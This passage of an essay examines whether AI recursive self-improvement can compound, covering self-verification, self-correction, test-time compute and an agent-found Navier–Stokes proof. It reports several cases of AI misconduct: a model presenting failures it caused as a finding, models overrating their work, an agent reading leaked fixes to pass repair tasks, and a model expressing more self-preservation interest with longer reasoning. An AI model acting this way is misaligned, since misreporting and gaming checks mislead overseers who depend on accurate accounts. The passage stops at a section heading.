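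Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether steady percentage growth is the right benchmark. A doubling today does add far more transistors than a doubling in 1971 did. But percentage growth seems the right measure for an intelligence explosion, because an explosion means that the percentage keeps rising.

The better reply is that growing research effort can offset falling productivity, which is how Bloom and colleagues explain why chip density kept doubling. Human effort grows slowly, but automated effort would grow with every improvement in the software. Chan and colleagues express the balance between effort and difficulty as r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. (This r differs from the ratio of successive gains used earlier, though 1 is the critical value for both.) If r is 1.4, twice the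 effort eventually makes the software about 2.6 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.6 times as many automated researchers. In this example, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90% ranges extend well below 1, the lowest to 0.38. Using the average of the central estimates, and assuming full automation and no shortage of chips or data, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But the formula has the same flaw as Solomonoff's model, because it gives infinitely many doublings in about 19 months. The forecast therefore depends on the formula holding until shortly before it must fail. Chan and colleagues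 acknowledge that such models break down in the limit. They also warn that laboratories were rapidly adding computing power in the years the estimates cover, which may have made research effort look more productive than it was. Leaving out gains from later training and better scaffolds has the opposite effect.

A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration. Each extra point on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, but even a generous reading of developers' self-reported gains gives about 9%. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the paper suggests that the effect is getting stronger. The current evidence favours levelling off if outside inputs stop growing, but this may not hold for later models.

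### Whose improvement it is

Salvaggio accepts that models have become much better at coding and mathematics. In a November 2026 essay, he asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Something has to supply the signal that counts as success, and something has to change that signal when it stops producing progress. Whether those things belong to the "self" depends on where one draws the boundary around the system.

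Much of the signal that AI models learn from currently comes from people. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to build practice tasks for AI. For instance, a specialist in cross-border company buyouts might prepare a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Laboratories buy thousands of these environments and train models in them. It would be odd to say that a model trained this way had improved itself at finance, since a finance expert designed the exercise and decided what counted as a good answer.

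Salvaggio compares a system with no outside direction to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, looping the sound until it becomes a howl. He suspects that AI agents, which are many copies of the same trained model, will likewise converge on the same few tasks, because amplification needs varied input. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't quite show that the process dies out. Acoustic feedback amplifies sound up to the limit of the equipment, but loses all but a few frequencies. The equivalent would be AI that becomes extremely good at tasks a computer can grade and hardly better at anything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and automatic grading may be enough to cover much of AI research.

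Proponents can answer the question about the "self" by dropping the word. If models, staff, suppliers and chips together form a loop that keeps accelerating, the consequences follow whether or not the models deserve the credit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* focuses on self-sustaining acceleration rather than the term itself, to avoid confusion from inconsistent definitions. invertedpassion argues that a crude form of recursive improvement has already begun, since agents now help build the training environments. These are good replies on the question of speed. Salvaggio's question still matters for deciding how much of the past gains to credit to the models, and for identifying who could stop the process, since people can interrupt a loop that depends on their work.

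He also points out who benefits. His essay appeared in the week of Anthropic's planned initial public offering, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Shortly before, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR says Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind the estimate. invertedpassion acknowledges the commercial interest and the redactions but still thinks the acceleration is real. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw in Anthropic's earlier essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

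A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, and not all the research with industry ties favours the companies' case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author works at METR, found the feedback too weak to sustain itself. But the redactions are a weakness, because outsiders can't check the evidence METR found most useful.

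## Whether a model can judge its own answers

Both sides of the argument accept that a model can easily write many candidate answers, but they disagree about whether it can tell the good ones from the bad. A model that can do this can keep its best work without outside help; otherwise, another round of self-improvement may add as many mistakes as it removes. Optimists often start from the observation that checking is easier than solving. Confirming that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051, for example, is much quicker than finding them. This fact about arithmetic doesn't show that a language model can spot the errors in an answer it has just written.

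### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure a model's judgement by how much its answers improve when it filters them. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, which is simply its accuracy when answers are either right or wrong. A judge g gives each answer a score û<sub>g</sub>, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 for answers above some threshold and 0 for the rest. Weighting f's answers in this way produces a new mix of answers, f[w(û<sub>g</sub>)]. The generation-verification gap is the difference in average score:

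gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û<sub>g</sub>)]) − J(f)

When a model judges its own work, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model gets a question right in 60% of its attempts and, when judging its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so about 82% of the answers it keeps are right, which is 22 percentage points higher than before filtering. More generally, if the model is right with probability p and accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, its accuracy after filtering is pa/(pa + (1 − p)b). This is higher than p whenever a is greater than b, so even a poor judge helps a little, but one that accepts everything doesn't help.

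The 82% figure assumes the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. If the model always solved 60% of the questions and always failed the other 40%, filtering couldn't help, because there would be no right answers to pick on the questions it fails. In an intermediate case, with a 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, the same judge would raise accuracy to about 76%.

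Measured gaps tend to be much smaller. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from models of several families and had the models judge them in three ways. The models gave a probability to the word "Correct", wrote an assessment ending in a score or a verdict, or compared answers in a knockout tournament. In one comparison, the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from single checks. It gained 3.7 points when an answer had to pass three of them, so the checks probably caught partly different errors.

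On mathematics problems, and with the more stable judging methods, filtering recovered a larger share of the missing accuracy in models that had used more computation in their original training. (In the worked example, that share is 22 points out of a possible 40, or about 55%.) The gap in points showed no such trend. Song and colleagues also paired generators with judges of different sizes, and the results suggest a reason. A bigger judge widens the gap, but a bigger generator narrows it because its mistakes are harder to detect. Scaling up a model that judges its own answers has both effects. The growing share gives some support to people who expect compounding, but they can't assume that each stronger model will gain more points than the last from judging itself.

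Very small models gained nothing from nearly all of the judging methods, even on tests where they solved some of the problems. More surprisingly, most models could not improve by checking their own completed 4-by-4 Sudoku grids, although this only requires looking for repeated digits and confirming that the original clues are still there. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest improved, from about 9% accuracy to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included plenty of mathematical checking but little Sudoku checking. If so, a model can fail to judge answers that are easy to check in principle when it has seen little checking of that kind in training.

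### When a second look does harm

Filtering chooses among finished answers. Self-correction, in which a model rereads an answer and rewrites it, is riskier because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. For example, a model might start with 80% of its answers right, then spoil 10% of those and repair 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would lose 8 right ones and gain 6, so its accuracy would fall to 78%, even though it is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

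Let p be the accuracy before revision, s the share of right answers that the model spoils and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy after revision is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c. Revision helps only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils, which means that (1 − p)c > ps, or

c/s > p/(1 − p)

| Accuracy before revision | How many times the spoil rate the repair rate must exceed | Repair rate needed if the model spoils 10% |
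|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | over 10% |
| 80% | 4 | over 40% |
| 90% | 9 | over 90% |
| 95% | 19 | impossible |

With a spoil rate of 10%, a model that starts above about 91% accuracy will get worse even if it repairs all its mistakes. So as a model's first attempts improve, it needs better judgement to keep self-correction from lowering its accuracy. Filtering only requires a to be greater than b, however accurate the model's first attempts are.

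Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend this calculation to many rounds. If s and c stay constant, accuracy approaches c/(c + s) from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − s − c. The model in the example approaches 75%, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, then 76.8%, then 76.1%. A model with the same rates that started at 50% would rise to 60%, then 66%, then 69.6%. Yang and colleagues describe c/(c + s) as an upper bound, which is true only for models that start below it.

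The researchers tested the formula on eight models and eight sets of questions. In each case they estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. When they artificially changed a model's starting accuracy, it still ended up at the same level. The tests covered only one kind of self-correction, in which the researchers asked the question again and the model saw its latest answer but no outside feedback. Within that setting, the gains from repeatedly revising the same answer do not compound. In the example, each gain is 0.6 times the one before, so accuracy has to level off.

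### Early gains and answer keys

The break-even condition helps explain a dispute from 2023 over whether self-correction worked at all. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a model criticises its own draft, then uses the criticism to rewrite it. On a test of writing text that includes certain concepts, Self-Refine raised the score from 44 to 67. Huang, Chen and colleagues reran the test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found a smaller gain, from 53 to 61. They noticed that the request for feedback explained the task better than the original request. When they explained the task more fully in the original request, the first draft scored 82, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.

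Two other methods, RCI and Reflexion, had shown gains on reasoning problems, but they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the key, the model never revises a right answer, so s is zero and accuracy can't fall. Over repeated rounds, accuracy will approach 100% for any constant repair rate above zero. Huang and colleagues repeated these experiments with the key and then without it, leaving the model to decide whether to keep its answer.

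| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
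| Llama-2, common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

The figures for GPT-4 and Llama-2 come from 200 questions per test, so a drop of two or three points could be chance. But none of the models ended above its starting accuracy on either test. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell so far on the common-sense questions that it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. These are multiple-choice questions whose wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer may push it to switch. The wording of the request also mattered. When they asked Llama-2 to verify its mathematics answers and explain, its accuracy after one revision was 58%, compared with 43.5% when they asked it to report any serious problems. Even with the first wording, its accuracy fell to 41.5% after two revisions.

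The gains with the answer key are less impressive than they look, because random guessing with the key would do almost as well. Each common-sense question has five options. If a program replaced GPT-3.5's wrong first answers with random untried options, using the key to check each guess, two rounds would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% by revising its answers. Having several copies of a model criticise one another also did not help much. On school mathematics, nine responses produced in a debate gave 83.0% accuracy, while a simple vote among nine separate answers gave 88.2%.

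Nobody has an answer key for a new problem, but sometimes there is another reliable check. A test suite can stop a coding agent from rewriting code that already works, much as an answer key would, though only for the behaviour the tests cover. Huang and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against unaided self-correction in the models of 2023, but they are little evidence about whether a model can correct itself when it can run its code and see whether it fails.

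### Teaching a model to check

Since 2023, developers have trained models heavily on mathematics and programming problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether getting better at solving problems also makes a model better at checking solutions. They used three small Qwen models, training one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another copy only to decide whether its own solutions were right. They then had both copies judge solutions written by a different model, and compared how well the copies solved problems themselves.

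| Model size (parameters) | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to check | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training the models to solve problems had almost no effect on the smallest model's judgement and made the middle one's worse. Training them to check answers improved judgement in all three. Models trained only to check also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The paper concludes that learning to check helps with solving, but not the reverse. The largest model fits this conclusion less well, because training it to solve gave most of the improvement in judgement that training it to check did. The asymmetry may therefore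 shrink with size, but the experiment included no larger models to test this.

The training seems to have taught the models to notice mistakes, not just to sound careful. Earlier studies had found that many passages where a model appears to recheck its work have little effect on its final answer, which the paper calls "fake" verification. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check reached similar accuracy to its counterpart with about a quarter as much text. When the researchers gave the models partly written solutions containing planted errors, the model trained to check recovered more often.

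This is good evidence that judgement is a trainable skill, but the training used outside information that a closed loop lacks. A program compared each of the models' solutions with a reference answer, and the models learned to predict the result. A model trained in this way might then be able to judge answers to new problems that have no reference answers. In the smallest model, the trained judge did improve the results of a vote among 32 answers, but only slightly. The largest improvement, from 3.3% to 6.7% on a 30-question competition paper, was one more correct answer. Whether the skill carries over from mathematics to subjects without clear answers is still unknown.

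### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Factual answers are harder for a model to judge than mathematical ones because there is often no working to check. If a model hasn't learned who won an election, thinking about its own guess won't help much. As expected, Song and colleagues found that filtering added less than one point to the accuracy of Qwen-2 models of every size on 3,610 trivia questions, although the largest model answered about 41% of them correctly.

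Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and taught them to eight open models. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and by less.

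Commercial models show a similar difference. On basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half of the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If the filtering formula applied with these rates, accuracy would rise from 50% to 87%. This is almost certainly too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the false scores. A model's own wrong answers are usually ones it treated as likely, so it will probably have more trouble rejecting them, and good judgement of other people's claims is weak evidence that it can correct itself. This may explain why Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether GPT 5.4 could improve its answers by filtering them, so the two results are compatible.

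Davidson and colleagues also found that models can keep accepting an outdated answer after they learn a new one. They rewrote their training texts to give a new answer to each question and trained the models again. The models began to give the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both answers. This makes a and b nearly equal, so filtering can't remove the outdated answer. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 had a milder form of the problem. When checking whether a song held a given position in the American music charts, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

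Higher reasoning settings made no meaningful difference to how often the models recalled facts or how well they judged statements overall, but they made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. This fits the argument from information theory that thinking alone adds no new facts.

### Bias towards its own work

When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10. Inflated scores do limited harm to filtering, as long as right answers get a 10 more often than wrong ones. They do more harm when a system uses the score to decide whether its work is finished, or when a developer reports the score as a measure of quality.

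Open-ended work gives a model more room to overrate itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models some of the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and graded it as they would grade an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although it had chosen the limit itself and so had the information needed to catch the mistake.

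Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its AI capabilities index. In a separate test, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answer "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which is another sign that models overrate their own work.

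These findings don't establish that a model favours work because it is its own. In the October tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one. A model with poor taste in charts might prefer the cluttered one whoever drew it. To separate favouritism from poor taste, researchers would have to hide who made each piece of work and compare how a model judges its own output with how it judges equally good output from elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models preferred a stronger model's output to their own, which is some evidence against a universal bias.

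For self-improvement, whether a model's errors in judgement consistently lean one way may matter more than what causes them. Random errors make its judgements less useful for filtering answers, but a model that consistently prefers its own cluttered charts will keep choosing them, and having it check more charts won't help.

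## Whether a model gains by deciding how long to think

A model can give better answers without changing its weights by spending more computation on each question. In the simplest case, it writes a longer reasoning trace before answering. Many current models also decide how long the trace should be, which is the clearest example of an AI system directing its own computation. This belongs to the smallest of the five loops, improving a single answer. The gain depends on how the system uses the extra computation and whether anything can recognise a right answer.

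### Ways to spend a thinking budget

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) sorts the methods into long reasoning traces, repeated revision, parallel attempts and tree search. The results of parallel attempts depend heavily on how the system chooses among them, so it helps to treat voting and verification separately.

A longer trace lets the model do more work before it answers. But its mistakes also stay in the text and can cause errors in later steps.

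Unlike deciding how long to think, revision starts from a finished answer. The self-correction experiments showed that revising without an outside check can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

To take a vote, the system asks the model the same question several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program then returns the most common final answer. This requires no judge, but the program must be able to tell when two answers are the same, so voting suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays or proofs.

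A system with a verifier also generates many attempts, but it returns one that the verifier accepts or scores highest.

Search over partial solutions checks steps before the whole solution is written. The model writes several possible first steps, a scorer rates them, and the program keeps the most promising ones for the model to extend. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 32 tries, so the model would write about 160 steps on average to succeed. If a reliable check caught each wrong step immediately, the model would need about two tries per step, or ten in all. But if the scorer rejects the only good first step, the search can't find the solution, however long it continues.

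### What ten attempts are worth

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, so at least one is right 89% of the time. This figure is the model's pass@10. For a success rate p and k attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A user who needs one answer still has to pick the right one from the ten. A perfect verifier would find it whenever it was there, but whether a vote finds it depends on how the model's wrong answers are distributed.

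| Attempts | Perfect verifier | Vote, if every wrong answer is different | Vote, if the model gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 32% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 8% |

If every wrong answer is different, two right answers are enough to win the vote. In the last column, one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and the other wrong answers are all different. Ten votes still help a little, because they rule out the answers that appear only once. With a hundred votes, the common wrong answer usually wins. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves that, in general, if any wrong option is more likely than the right one, the accuracy of a vote falls towards zero as the number of votes grows.

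Voting among a model's attempts can select a wrong answer even when most of the attempts are right. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) analyses questions with several acceptable answers, such as a request for a counterexample. If 60% of the attempts are valid but split evenly between two answers, each gets 30% of the votes and loses to a single wrong answer with 40%. A verifier would accept either valid answer.

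The 89% figure also assumes that attempts fail independently. A model that misreads a question once may misread it every time. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that when a shared cause pushes most attempts towards the same error, no number of extra votes will correct it. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between votes, the vote share varies at least as much as it would with ten independent votes, however many attempts the system makes.

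In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each answered each of 150 questions 16 times. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect verifier choosing among the responses would therefore have beaten the majority vote by about nine percentage points, but it could not have helped in the remaining 12% of cases, where every response was wrong.

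Real verifiers make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more on harder problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds in 20% of attempts, 83% of the accepted answers are right. If it succeeds in only 1%, about 17% are right, because each right answer comes with 99 wrong ones, of which about five get through. Making more attempts doesn't improve that percentage.

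### How a model learns to set its own budget

A developer can teach a model to limit how long it thinks by penalising length during reinforcement learning. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) subtract 0.01. Another 5,000 tokens subtract 0.05, so they raise the expected score only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. The model doesn't have to calculate this, because training makes it more likely to stop at lengths that earned high scores. A different penalty per token produces a different level of effort.

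*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers control how long their models reason. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a penalty per token that depended on an adjustable effort value. The Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a budget set for each problem. Other methods don't rely on a penalty. An external limit interrupts the reasoning of Qwen3 models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss learned to follow effort words in its instructions. "High effort" can therefore mean quite different things in different models.

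According to Anthropic's developer guide *Adaptive thinking*, the user chooses an effort level, and Claude decides on each request whether to think and for how long. At low effort, it may skip thinking on simple tasks, while at maximum effort it always thinks. The effort level is only guidance, but a separate, strict cap on total output can cut Claude off before it finishes.

Asking a model to keep to a token budget may not work. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model wrote 433 tokens of reasoning on school mathematics problems when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its reasoning tended towards a length that suited the problem, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

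Models aren't yet very good at choosing how much to think. When Sun and colleagues had models pick an effort level from the task description alone, they did no better overall than random allocation. This is a harder test than adaptive thinking, since a model may discover that a problem is difficult only after it starts. But the models also used more effort than they needed while working. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off wasn't always cheaper. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made about 21 calls per task, compared with about 5 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

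A longer reasoning trace can be a sign that a model is stuck. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared people and models on visual puzzles. The models' effort tracked difficulty, in that they wrote more on the puzzles that took people longer. On any given puzzle, however, the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, while the reverse was true of people. The models kept going, often with more hedging, when further thought may no longer have been helping.

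### Returns to more thinking

According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), Snell and colleagues (2024) studied how accuracy grows with repeated attempts and self-correction, and proposed a strategy for getting the most out of a given amount of computation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* cites their work as part of the evidence that a small model that uses its thinking time well can sometimes outperform a much larger one.

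In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose smoothly with more computation, both during training and while answering. OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount used. If every tenfold increase in computation added 10 points, for example, going from 60% to 90% would take a thousand times as much. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* reports a similar, approximately logarithmic relationship for repeated attempts. In both cases, the gains diminish rather than compound, because they require exponentially more computation.

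The gains can still be large, especially on hard problems. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), raising the effort setting increased accuracy on difficult competition mathematics problems from 25.3% to 65.6%, and did not reduce accuracy on any of eight reasoning benchmarks. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step, also found that more effort consistently helped, with diminishing returns. Near the highest effort settings, there may be little left to gain. In *GIM* (2026), which tests tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, moving GPT 5.4 Pro from high to extra-high effort made a difference well within the margin of error.

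Agents show a less regular pattern. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. This is weak evidence of harm, because each task ran only once per setting. In a separate test with four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

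Some apparent gains from higher effort came from finding leaked answers. In a set of software repair tasks, the project's history sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Benchmark scores may therefore rise with the thinking budget because the model searches better for leaked answers as well as because it reasons better.

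Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only if an external check rejects the result. On the command-line tasks, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% at a fixed high setting to 84.3% and cut the cost by 30.5%. A higher success rate is to be expected, since the model gets a second attempt and the check keeps a successful first attempt from being replaced. Two attempts at high effort with the same check might have done as well or better. The cost saving is more informative, though four of the eight models cost more with this method on these tasks.

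### When longer thinking does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning would make models less accurate. In one, the prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. It often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant material. When models had to predict grades in another task, longer reasoning led them to rely on plausible but misleading clues, though giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this.

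The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked for different budgets, and they also let models choose their own length, drew five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. When a model chooses the length, a long response may be a result of confusion rather than its cause. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting task fell from 70% to 30% as the responses it chose to write got longer, but did not fall in the same way when the researchers asked for longer reasoning. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4's longer responses were less accurate when it chose the length, but it became more accurate when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Claude's accuracy on the counting task declined with both methods, which is much better evidence that extra thinking can do harm.

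Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so overthinking does not occur on every task. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned longer, so a safety test at one thinking budget may not predict behaviour at another.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for where a model should have stopped reasoning. They cut each reasoning trace after every step and made the model answer immediately. If it gave the right answer at an earlier step but finished with a wrong one, they counted the extra reasoning as harmful. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised the average accuracy of several image-and-text models by nearly 10 percentage points.

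That figure overstates what a better stopping rule could achieve. Finding the first right answer requires the answer key, and a model that changes its guess at every step gets many chances to be right, as in pass@k. Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful overthinking was more common on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what lucky guesses would produce, which suggests that some of the effect is real. But stopping earlier reduced wasted reasoning without reducing harmful overthinking, so the models would still need a way to recognise a right answer.

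The point at which a model starts to overthink varies with the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that it came at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Thinking longer can also hurt when time is limited. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses games such as Tetris, in which a model can choose a good position for a falling piece but finish thinking too late to move it there.

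Some current models still do worse at their highest effort setting. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gave AI agents 25 minutes to debug a neural network. Across 42 problems, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 28% at extra-high. On a subset of nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol showed no consistent pattern, scoring 49% at low effort, 35% at medium and 50% at extra-high. The time limit penalizes long deliberation, and many of the differences are no larger than the noise.

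### Ten thousand agents and a checked proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

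OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. Staff also shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

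The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, out of 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, though the unreleased model OpenAI used may have cost more or less to run.

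A strict check makes a search of this size worthwhile. If 10,000 agents each submitted a proof and the verifier accepted 5% of wrong ones, one correct proof could be hard to find among the roughly 500 wrong ones it accepted. With a proof checker, one correct proof is enough. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but they don't have to trust the system that found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

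However, OpenAI says the Lean work came after the search, so a mixture of the agents' own judgement and direction from staff probably separated promising ideas from bad ones during the 88 hours. Mathematics suits this approach because a reader can test an argument line by line before it is complete. The result is therefore also evidence that the agents could judge mathematical work well enough to make progress.

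It is weaker evidence of how much each additional agent contributed, because OpenAI switched to a further trained version of the model during the search and didn't report a comparison with fewer agents or an older model. OpenAI also began the search after hearing rumours about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Willison suggests that just knowing an unpublished solution exists could lead someone to spend millions looking for it.

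Extra computation may help much less when there is no reliable way to check the answer. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) asks agents to organise scattered information into a coherent hierarchy. GPT-5.6 Terra's average score fell by 1.0 point at higher effort, which could be chance, and a majority vote over three runs added only 0.5 points for three times the computation. Using the reference answer to choose the best of the three runs added 4.5 points. Better judgement would therefore have helped, but even perfect judgement could only have used what was in those three attempts. These results come from one model and a small number of runs, so they don't rule out larger gains from a much wider search.

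### A better answer or a better model

The Navier–Stokes proof was a lasting addition to mathematics, but finding it didn't by itself change the model's weights or make the model better at mathematics. Agents built on the earlier result about fluids without viscosity, but they received it as text, so the improvement was in their stored notes. Another model replaced theirs partway through the search, and its training run had begun before the search started.

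If a model solves a problem on 20% of single attempts, ten attempts and a perfect verifier raise its success rate to 89%. But the user pays for up to ten attempts on every new problem, and the gain disappears when the budget returns to one. If a developer trained the model on the answers that passed the check, and it then succeeded more often on its first attempt at new problems, that improvement would remain without the extra attempts.

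## Whether training on its own reasoning adds new ability

Self-training means training a model on reasoning or judgements that it produced itself. It can raise scores, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems that were out of its reach or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. If it only adds reliability, the gains end once the model is reliable on those problems, and self-training can't compound without some other source of progress.

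### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

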